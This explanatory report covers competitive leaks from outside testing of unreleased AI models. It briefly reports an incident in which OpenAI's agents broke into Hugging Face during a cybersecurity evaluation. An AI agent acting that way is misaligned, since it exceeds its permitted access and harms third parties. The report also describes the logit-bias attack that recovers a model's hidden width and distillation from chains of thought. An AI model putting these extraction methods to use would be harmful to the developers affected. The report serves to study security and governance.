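# Competitive Leaks from Outside Testing of Unreleased AI Models

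## What do outside evaluators see before a model is released?

Companies that train the most capable AI models often let outside evaluators examine a new model before releasing it. The evaluators look for unintended behaviour, weaknesses in the company's safeguards, and dangerous abilities such as skill at hacking. To do this, they have to see things that the company keeps from its rivals. A competitive leak occurs when some of what they learn reaches another company or state that can use it to compete.

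AI developers choose whether to let outside evaluators test their unreleased models. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law required outside evaluation in the autumn of 2026, and the European Union's AI Act only recommended it. A developer that fears a leak can therefore show evaluators less, and much of the argument about leaks has been about access.

### Who does the testing

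The best-known nonprofit evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), of Berkeley, California, which measures how much an AI system can do on its own and how it might escape its developer's control. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, studies behaviours including deception and manipulation. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* page lists Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as having provided access and tokens, the units in which developers meter model use.

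Some evaluators are businesses. Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, evaluates Anthropic's models, and Anthropic pays for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Goodfire makes tools for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network as it computes. OpenAI named it as an outside assessor in November 2026, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. Whether Goodfire is called an evaluator or a contractor makes little difference to the risk of leaks, since its staff will look inside OpenAI's models either way.

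Governments also test models. The US does so through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the UK through the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Developers have the separate worry that a government may use what its testers learn for its own purposes.

### From a text box to the source code

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three things a developer can limit: access to the model, information about it, and time. An evaluator may have plenty of one and little of another.

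The most limited form of access is called black-box access. The evaluator sends prompts to the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another, and reads the responses, but can't see the model's internal workings. This allows the evaluator to test how the model responds and whether a cleverly written prompt can get past its safeguards. Even this limited access reveals how capable an unreleased model is, which would be useful to a competitor.

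Ordinary answers can understate a model's ability, however, because developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters, called classifiers, on their inputs and outputs. Some evaluators therefore receive versions with reduced safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that do not refuse. These versions show what a user could get by breaking through the safeguards. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that developers supply CAISI with such versions. The agreements CAISI signed in May 2026 also provide for models with no safeguards at all, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026).

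A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer, which developers often hide from customers. An evaluator who can read it can more easily tell whether a model could not do a task or instead refused or held back. The chain of thought can also contain dangerous reasoning that doesn't appear in the answer. In a six-week pilot due to start in early December 2026, Transluce staff will have access to raw chains of thought from a handful of OpenAI's models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

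Behind the words are numbers. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or a piece of one), and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Grey-box access gives the evaluator some of these figures, usually as logarithms, and sometimes part of the model's internal state as well. A small calculation shows why testers want them. Suppose a model writes a certain dangerous passage once in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times will miss it entirely about 90 per cent of the time, since 0.999 to the power of 100 is roughly 0.905. With the log-probabilities, the evaluator can take the passage, add up the figures for its tokens in order, and so obtain the probability of the whole:

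log P(passage) = Σ log P(token | all the text before it)

An evaluator does not need to wait for the model to write the passage by chance. Charnock and colleagues warn that the evaluator could also use the same figures to work out parts of the model's architecture, such as its size, its components and how it processes information.

With white-box access, the whole system is open to the evaluator. The evaluator can inspect activations, the values that pass through the network as it runs, and gradients, which measure how a small change in any part of the network would change the result. The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples the evaluator chooses. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability that the developer's training suppressed, so a test without it may make an unsafe model look safe. Evaluators can use some of these tools through an API while the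 model stays on the developer's machines.

Access also depends on when testers see the model. Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and outside testers have often worked only on the last one, shortly before release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. Under a November 2026 agreement, METR will sample checkpoints from OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful attempts at a task. It will also read recordings of those attempts, and should then be able to see when an unwanted behaviour appeared. Testers with access to earlier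 checkpoints still may not be able to examine the model's internal workings. Apollo's agreement lets its staff send queries to intermediate versions, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relied on reporting by TechCrunch.

The deepest access covers the developer's own work as well as the model. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how OpenAI offered its assessors source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems, technical documentation and conversations with the researchers responsible, depending on what each assessment needed. Source code and training records show what the developer rewarded, on which data, and where it intervened to correct the model. A model that hides its mistakes may have learned to do so because training rewarded it, and questioning the finished model would not settle that. Staff interviews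 provide information that nobody wrote down. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026).

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, with access to some or all of the systems its staff use. That access varies widely. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees at Anthropic have company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, and that only customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Transluce, by contrast, says its position inside OpenAI is not comparable to employee-level access. Von Arx noted that none of OpenAI's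 assessors can read the company's internal Slack, where much of the informal discussion takes place.

Researchers have asked for more access than anyone has yet granted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that auditors also see compute allocation (how a company divides its computing power among projects) and governance records, in proportion to the scope of the audit. Many evaluators work from the outside and with little time. NPR reported that SecureBio and OpenAI agreed on five business days for testing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, but SecureBio got four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

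### What counts as a leak

A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A model's architecture is a good example because knowing it could save a rival a lot of expensive trial and error. Anthropic keeps it even from the METR staff in Anthropic's own offices. A company that showed its methods to outside evaluators without a promise of confidentiality might find it hard to argue later that it had taken reasonable steps to protect them.

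Competitive intelligence is any knowledge of a rival's abilities, methods or plans that helps a company or state compete with it, whether or not the law would protect that knowledge. It can include the name of a developer that has just booked a test. METR (2026), describing how it protects confidential information, puts the capabilities of unreleased models, the timing of evaluations and the identity of the developer in its most restricted category. Only the researchers directly involved know these things, and they refer to the model by a codename. A competitor who heard that METR was testing a particular company's model this week would learn nothing technical, but could reasonably guess that a release was coming.

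Two other kinds of loss, weight theft and distillation, often come up in the same conversations. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without knowing how its makers built it. Charnock and colleagues treat weight theft as a danger of deeper model access, and providing access through an API is one way to address it. In distillation, a customer with an ordinary account sends a model a large number of questions and trains a second model on the answers, without any evaluator being involved.

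Leaks of knowledge through an evaluator are harder to prevent than theft of a model's weights or suspicious mass querying. An evaluator may leave with tacit knowledge, which is know-how that a person remembers and can pass on without copying any files. A developer can keep weights on locked servers and monitor traffic for customers who send suspicious volumes of questions, but neither measure stops an evaluator from remembering which training method worked.

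### How the access grew

When OpenAI prepared GPT-4 for release in March 2023, it gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluations team later became METR. The team could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. METR has since said that neither this work nor its work on Anthropic's Claude was an audit. It described both as informal pilots or research collaborations, done under non-disclosure agreements and with no right to share its findings outside the companies. Those restrictions and the evaluators' limited access made leaks a small problem.

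In August 2024, the US government's AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that promised it access to major new models before and after their release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. Formal agreements have not always led to long tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and UK AISI each had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

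Early in 2026, outside testing began to shift from models about to go on sale to models that developers were already using themselves. In the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test its most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. Anthropic also gave METR the complete version of its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, while the public got a redacted one. METR (2026) reviewed both the report's argument and the redactions. Such documents show an evaluator the developer's private reasoning as well as its models.

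CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which brought the total to five developers. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 terms of those two earlier agreements to suit the Trump administration's priorities. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

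Evaluators' move into developers' offices followed the Hugging Face break-in. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators with employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Within days Anthropic named Accenture as its first partner, and NPR reported that Accenture's evaluators would have employee-like access. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR had begun to receive such access, but Reuters described the company's other partnerships as early-stage and more limited. Anthropic now sorts evaluators into three tiers, and only METR is in the top one.

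OpenAI followed on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part, with six people inside the company for four months, is the longest of those with a published length. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the terms "scoped rules of access".

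## What could a rival learn from what an evaluator knows?

Evaluators learn some things that will be public within weeks and others that a developer hopes never to publish. Helen Toner, interim head of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and an OpenAI board member from 2021 to 2023, tried to separate the two in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026). She listed four things a rival might want to take from an AI company: the trained models, the "algorithmic secrets" behind them (privately held insights and techniques for designing and training models), the training data, and the designs of AI chips. She also listed what governments and the public most need to know, including the results of capability tests, the goals that companies train their models to pursue, and how far AI has begun to automate AI research. She pointed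 out that the two lists hardly overlap.

Toner was arguing for rules that would make companies disclose more. Her point applies well to evaluators who only run tests, but less well to those who moved into developers' offices in the autumn of 2026, because some of them can also see source code and training data. Timing also matters, because a test result that is harmless on release day may be valuable to a competitor two months earlier.

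### How capable the model is

Even an evaluator with only black-box access can learn roughly what a model can do, and some evaluators also get the developer's own figures. At the fullest level of disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe, the developer hands over transcripts of its attempts to break the model's safeguards and its complete internal evaluation reports, including methods, thresholds and results.

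The most useful thing a rival company could learn may be that something is possible. When OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, it showed that a model could score better by working longer on a problem, but it didn't publish how it had trained them. Many groups then tried to reproduce the result, according to *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), which was itself one of these attempts. A company that had heard the news from an evaluator could have moved researchers and computing power to the problem months earlier, and it would have had more reason to trust the evaluator than the usual rumours.

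A hostile government might use an evaluator's results to help identify which company has a model worth stealing. Delaney and Acharya (2025) wrote in *The Hidden AI Frontier* that well-known models spend months inside their companies before release. They argued that a country that wanted to draw level with the leaders, and not just follow closely behind, would have to steal models during those months.

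Most of this becomes public soon after release, because customers and independent testers can measure the model themselves. Developers sometimes announce results long before release. By August 2025, it was widely known that an OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, though the company was still months away from releasing it.

Evaluators with helpful-only versions, however, measure how a model performs with its safeguards off, which customers do not see. These results would probably interest attackers and foreign governments more than commercial competitors. Delaney and Acharya expected models that companies keep for their own use to become more important, because a company whose AI speeds up its own research has little reason to sell the same help to its competitors. Such a model is never released, so an evaluator may be the only outsider who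 knows how good it is.

Leaked results can also become outdated. Charnock and colleagues note that a model may change significantly in the last 20 business days before release, so the version an evaluator tested may differ from the one customers get.

### When the model will come out

Anyone who tests a model shortly before release can guess the release date, even with little access to the model. Evaluators with more time can guess it earlier. According to Charnock and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. An evaluator who gets that long knows the likely date about a month ahead, though many get much less time.

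A competitor that knew the release date could bring its own launch forward, cut prices just beforehand, or persuade a large customer to delay signing a contract. The information loses this value on release day.

If a government agency takes 30 days to review a model before its release, and someone involved tells a rival on the first day, the rival gets a month's warning. One way to judge what that month is worth is to compare it with how long models hold the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests of language models. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model has stayed on top for about seven weeks, according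 to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

Suppose developer A has a finished model that would lead the index for 49 days, until developer B released a better one. If only A has to wait 30 days for a review, it leads for 19 days, losing about 60 per cent of its time in the lead. If B has to wait 30 days too, A still leads for 49 days, starting a month later than planned.

If the date leaks to B and B faces no review, B can stop A from ever taking the lead by finishing its own model 19 days early, which may be feasible for a model that is nearly ready. If B faces the same review, it would have to submit its model on the day it heard the news, 49 days ahead of its plan. A leaked date is therefore much more dangerous when the review applies to only some developers.

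The comparison shows that a month is a long time in this industry. It doesn't show that a delay or a leak would cost a developer 60 per cent of its advantage, for several reasons:

- The index ranks models, and some of the changes at the top happened inside one company. The leaders that Epoch AI lists include o3 followed by o3-pro, both from OpenAI, and a developer that replaces its own best model has lost nothing. Companies therefore hold the lead for longer than their individual models do.
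- Many of the leads are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is less than two points in seven weeks, while the 90 per cent interval around o3's score is more than three points wide.
- Epoch changed the index's method on 4 November 2026, as Epoch AI's *Our latest work* records, so the seven-week figure might come out differently today.
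- Customers don't all switch when a new model takes the top place, so a week at the top of an index is not the same as a week of extra sales.

A month's warning also matters less to a competitor that is further behind. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones on the index by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to 14 months. A Chinese developer seven months behind couldn't use 30 days' notice to launch first. It would mainly learn when it could start questioning the new model and training on the answers.

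Release plans also matter to investors. A company preparing to sell shares to the public has to persuade buyers of its future earnings, which for an AI developer depend heavily on its next model. Someone who knows that a launch will slip, or that a new model did badly in tests, has information that could change the share price. US law generally forbids people from trading on important information they hold in confidence, or from passing it to others who will trade on it. A leak in the weeks before a share sale could also force the company to comment in public when its lawyers want it to say very little. Google and Meta already have public shareholders, so this is an everyday concern for them. An evaluator who works with several developers may know things that affect the shares of all of them.

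### How the model is put together

An evaluator can learn about a model's architecture by reading source code or technical documents, or by talking to staff. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed how to work out one part of the architecture from the model's answers, if they come with enough numerical data, such as token probabilities.

When a language model is about to write its next token, it holds a list of numbers that represents everything it has processed so far. The length of this list, *h*, is the model's width. The model then converts the list into one score for each token in its vocabulary, in a single multiplication:

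z(p) = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the model's internal list of *h* numbers, and z(p) is the list of scores. W is a grid of numbers fixed in training, with one row for each token and *h* columns. The vocabulary is much larger than *h*, the model's width. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, while the widths of the open LLaMA models range from 4,096 to 8,192. Only *h* of the scores are therefore independent, and the rest can be calculated from them.

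For example, a model might have three tokens and a width of two, with the third token's score always equal to the sum of the other two. An outsider who collects the scores for three prompts might see (2, 5, 7), (1, 3, 4) and (4, −1, 3). The third number in each list can be computed from the first two, so the outsider can conclude that the width is two.

Carlini and colleagues did the same on a large scale. They sent a model more random prompts than its width and used standard linear algebra to count how many of the resulting lists of scores were independent. Rounding errors make the count inexact, so they looked for the point where each further list suddenly added almost nothing. They checked the method on six open models with public widths and got within one of the right answer for five. For GPT-2 Small they found 757 instead of 768, and then discovered that the model uses only 757 of its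 dimensions.

Commercial services do not give customers the full list of scores. At the time, though, OpenAI showed customers the log-probabilities of the five most likely tokens and let them raise or lower the scores of tokens they chose, a setting called logit bias. The researchers used logit bias to push four tokens at a time into the visible five, next to a reference token that let them compare results between queries. They repeated this across the vocabulary to rebuild the whole list. They had OpenAI's permission to try this on five models.

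| OpenAI model | Width recovered | Cost of finding the width | Cost of copying the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | not published | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | not published | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. They agreed and deleted the data they had collected.

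The method recovers one layer, and Carlini and colleagues doubted that anyone could extend it to the rest of the model, because the earlier layers involve steps that can't be written as a single multiplication. They saw no immediate practical consequences from knowing this one layer. But wider models tend to be larger overall, so a competitor could use the width to roughly estimate what the model costs to run, and from that how low its owner could set the price. The competitor couldn't learn from the width how the developer trained the model.

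In their plain-language account, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), the researchers explain that in December 2023 they warned every company they knew to be vulnerable. Google introduced changes after the usual 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited customers' ability to combine logit bias with log-probabilities in one request. The attack is still possible but costs much more. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not exposed.

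A parallel study, *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, estimated the unpublished width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. Restricting logit bias did not stop every leak of this kind. In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues needed only 20 log-probabilities from one request to tell which number format a model used for its scores. They found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used a 32-bit format, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 used a 16-bit one.

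An evaluator whose grey-box access includes the raw scores would find the calculation far easier than Carlini and colleagues did. But even a hostile evaluator would learn only a few facts about the model's size and number format from the scores. The valuable parts of an architecture are the choices that make one model better or cheaper than another of the same size, and an evaluator would normally learn those from documents and conversations.

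Release does not make a closed model's architecture public. OpenAI left GPT-4's size, hardware and training method out of its technical report, citing the competitive landscape as one reason. Google withheld similar details about its PaLM 2 model. Such details tend to come out through independent measurements like these or through the press, as with a September 2026 report on the design of GPT-6 Astra. Companies that publish their models' weights, as Meta did with LLaMA, also reveal the architecture.

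### How the developer trained it

Toner wrote in her testimony that training methods are hard to protect, partly because an algorithmic secret is often a few sentences long and may be just one. It can be a step in the training recipe, a piece of practical know-how or an idea for new research. Researchers regularly take such secrets with them in their heads when they change employers, sometimes to another country.

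An evaluator learns little about any of this by sending prompts to a finished model. They can learn more from checkpoints and training records, and conversations with staff can reveal why the developer abandoned another approach. Training data also helps evaluators predict which dangerous abilities a model may have picked up. In the fullest disclosure that Charnock and colleagues describe, a developer shares the proportions of different kinds of data, the rules for including and excluding material, and its methods for generating artificial examples. They warn that a competitor could copy those choices. An evaluator could never memorise a training dataset, but could easily remember that a developer generated most of its maths examples with another model and threw out the easy ones.

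With this knowledge, a competitor could skip experiments that had already failed elsewhere. Charnock and colleagues also suggest that an evaluator who reviews several companies might pass on such knowledge unintentionally. An evaluator who has seen one developer fix a problem may find it hard not to look for the same fix at the next, and could hint at it through their questions.

In one case, a closely guarded training method gave OpenAI a lead of months. The company described the training of o1 only as large-scale reinforcement learning. By January 2025, about four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched o1 with its R1 model, using reinforcement learning on millions of samples, as Muennighoff and colleagues noted. DeepSeek made R1's weights public.

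DeepSeek may not have worked it all out alone, though. Toner cited a report in which Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of using more than 24,000 accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its models for distillation. She thought distillation was unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and stressed that many of their researchers are innovative. Distillation mostly supplies training data, which lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of its own work, but it can't copy a whole model. A competitor that has collected a model's answers would still need an insider, or an evaluator with an insider's access, to learn how the developer got the model to produce them.

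Toner also noted that trade secrets already sit on the companies' own systems, where spies can look for them. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. Showing an evaluator a training method adds another person who could leak it, and the extra risk depends on how well the company was already protecting the method.

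### The reasoning behind the answers

Charnock and colleagues list raw chains of thought under black-box access, the shallowest of their three depths of model access, because an evaluator can read them without seeing inside the model. But chains of thought are probably the most useful thing to a competitor that an evaluator sees at that depth, because a competitor can train on them directly.

The best-known demonstration is the s1 experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used Google's service to get a Gemini reasoning model's chain of thought and answer for each one. They cut the set to 1,000 by removing questions that two ordinary models could already solve and choosing from the rest across 50 subject areas, favouring questions that had produced long chains of thought. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from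 the Chinese company Alibaba, on the 1,000 examples. The training took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours.

They also intervened while the model was answering. Whenever it tried to stop thinking, they blocked the attempt and added "Wait" to its chain of thought, which made it continue and often led it to correct a mistake.

The team tested the model on 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition (AIME 2024), 500 other competition problems (MATH500), and 198 PhD-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

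| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, before training | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, trained on 1,000 examples | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with "Wait" added | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| Gemini model that supplied the examples | 60.0 | not tested | not tested |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |

On AIME, the small open model went from 8 correct answers out of 30 to 17, one fewer than the model it had learned from. It beat o1-preview in mathematics but scored well below it in science.

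AIME has only 30 questions, each worth more than three percentage points, so small differences in score mean little. The choice of examples mattered a great deal, since the model scored only 36.7 per cent on AIME with 1,000 examples picked at random. The examples did not have to be right, however, since the team's automatic grader judged only 53.6 per cent of the answers in the final set correct. The most worrying result for the method is that s1 without the "Wait" trick scored just 26.7 per cent on AIME 2025, so the 2024 score probably overstated its ability.

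Muennighoff and colleagues think 1,000 examples were enough because the base model had already seen huge amounts of reasoning in its original training, and the examples only brought that ability out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) repeats this explanation. If it is right, leaked chains of thought would mainly help competitors that already have a strong base model. In early 2025, such a leak would have given them a large advantage. As of late 2026, the leading developers all have their own reasoning models, and the experiment did not test whether 1,000 examples from a better model would improve a model that can already reason.

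One result suggests that the quality of the source model matters. A week after releasing s1, the team had DeepSeek's R1 answer the same 1,000 questions and trained the Qwen model again on the new chains of thought. Its score on AIME 2025 rose from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. An unreleased model that reasons better than anything on the market might therefore supply more valuable examples than any a competitor could buy. But the gain isn't automatic, as the team got worse results with Claude 3.7 as the source than with R1.

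Muennighoff and colleagues got Gemini's chains of thought without an evaluator's help, because in early 2025 Google's service still returned them to customers. When a developer hides a model's chains of thought, they stay hidden after release, and evaluators are among the few outsiders who can read them. But evaluators' transcripts would be poorly suited to the s1 method, because they come from tests of hacking, biology and deception, while the s1 team chose its questions carefully to teach mathematical and scientific reasoning.

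Stealing chains of thought also means copying files. The 1,000 s1 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, which would fit in an email attachment but which nobody could memorise. A developer can therefore protect them in much the same way as it protects other documents. The rest of the s1 recipe is to pick hard questions from many subjects and tell the model to wait when it tries to stop. This is harder to protect, because an evaluator who learned a trick like that at a developer could describe it in a short conversation.

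## Would a leak make developers race more dangerously?

A company that learns a rival's release date early may try to move its own launch forward. That would mean cutting something from its schedule, and safety testing is one of the easier things to cut. If the company cut that testing, the leak would harm people who have no stake in either company.

The private harm from a leak is the developer's loss of sales, pricing power and time in the lead. The public doesn't automatically share that loss, and customers may even gain if a rival releases an equally good model sooner. Public harm is an increase in the chance of an accident or misuse that hurts everyone. Whether a leak causes public harm depends on how competitors behave once they know more about each other, which economists and political scientists have studied with mathematical models of races.

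### A race in which the best score wins

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

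A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A large µ means that skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing its own choice alone, in three situations. For *n* teams, with Δ as the gap between the best two capabilities, they found:

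| What teams know | Winner's safety | Chance of disaster when µ is small |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ / (en) | 1 − µ / (en) |
| Only their own, *x* | x / (en − e + 1) | 1 − nµ / ((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) |
| Everyone's | Δ / e | 1 − µ / (e(n + 1)) |

Safety can't go above 1, so the last column changes once µ is large enough for some teams to reach complete safety.

The first formula is easiest to follow with two teams. If one lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Each loss it turns into a win is worth *s* instead of (1 − *e*)*s*, a gain of *se*. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it has made a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = ½, so *s* = µ/(2*e*). When a team knows its own capability, the calculation is similar, but a strong team expects to win anyway and so has more to lose by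 lowering its safety.

When everyone's capability is known, the leader has to worry about being undercut on safety. The second team can let the leader win and get a payoff of (1 − *e*)*s*, or it can win by dropping its own safety below *s* − Δ. It will let the leader win only if *s* − Δ is no more than (1 − *e*)*s*, so the leader has to keep *s* at or below Δ/*e*. That limit falls as the race gets closer, which forces the leader to cut precautions.

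In a hypothetical race with µ = 1, two teams have maximum enmity (*e* = 1). Team A has a capability of 0.9 and team B has 0.7.

- If neither knows any capability, both choose a safety of 0.5. A wins, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.
- If each knows only its own, A chooses 0.45 and B chooses 0.35. A wins again, and the chance of disaster is 55 per cent.
- If both know both, A can't stay at 0.45, because B would drop to just under 0.25 and win. A has to go down to 0.2, where B could beat it only by taking no precautions at all. The chance of disaster is 80 per cent.

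Now give B a capability of 0.1. The first two answers stay the same, but with full knowledge the chance of disaster falls to 20 per cent, because A can see that B is too far behind to threaten it. So knowledge makes close races worse and lopsided ones better. The averages over all possible pairs of capabilities, worked out from the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice*, show which effect wins:

| Enmity | µ | Nobody's capability known | Only own known | Everyone's known |
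|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 10 | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

When teams know only their own capability, the winner takes big risks only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if the other one is weak too. The chance of that falls as 1/µ². When everyone's capability is known, the winner takes big risks whenever the other team is close behind, even if both are strong, and the chance of that falls only as 1/µ. This is why the last two columns differ so much at µ = 10.

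In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the first situation, since nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Developers today know fairly well what their own models can do, so a leak moves them from the second situation towards the third. Even in this model, that increases the danger in only two of the four rows. Armstrong and colleagues noted that full knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners gives a large advantage.

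### A race that luck can decide

The model's strongest assumption is that the team with the highest score always wins, even if it is ahead by a hair. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped it. They kept the capabilities, the safety choice and the enmity, but let two states compete with a probability of winning that depends on their performance, *k* = capability − safety:

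P(i wins) = e^(m·kᵢ) / (e^(m·kᵢ) + e^(m·kⱼ))

Here e is the mathematical constant, not enmity, and *m* is what they call decisiveness. Suppose two equally capable rivals are level and one gives up an extra 0.2 of safety. Its chance of winning rises from 50 to 55 per cent if *m* is 1, to 77 per cent if *m* is 6, and to 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

As *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 model. The two papers also agree that rivals who know nobody's capability, not even their own, are never worse off than rivals who know only their own. They differ on whether public or private knowledge is more dangerous, which is the comparison that matters for leaks. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted (µ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), public knowledge is more dangerous when *m* is above 6, and private knowledge is more dangerous below that. The threshold would move with the other settings,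 but the reason for the switch is general. In a close public race, both sides cut corners because a small lead is worth so much, and they quickly stop when a small lead is worth less. A state that knows only its own capability has less reason to change course. If it is weak, it keeps taking risks in a race it might have abandoned had it known how far behind it was.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrated this with the arms races of the 1950s. In October 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union could have hundreds as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues think that credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the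 build-up. When the Soviet Union did show what it could do, by launching Sputnik, the two countries were close in the race, and President Eisenhower sped up an American programme he had been content to run slowly. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these examples to fit their model, so the examples show how it works but are weak evidence for it.

For AI, a lot depends on how decisive a small lead is. The frequent changes at the top of Epoch AI's index suggest that being slightly ahead doesn't win much for long. People who expect AI to speed up AI research would answer that the first company to achieve this could pull away permanently. Emery-Xu and colleagues also expect decisiveness to be high when a technology improves on an existing one in predictable steps, as language models have done for several years.

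In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's precautions matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's safety count, which fits AI better because companies that come second still release their models, and an accident could start with any of them. This change raised the risk regardless of what the rivals knew, because each state got less of the benefit of its own caution.

### What a real leak would change

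Both models compare cases where everybody knows with cases where nobody does, and in both cases everybody knows who knows what. A leak from an evaluator usually tells one company about another, and the second company may never find out. Emery-Xu and colleagues left spying for later work, but the two-team example can accommodate this kind of leak.

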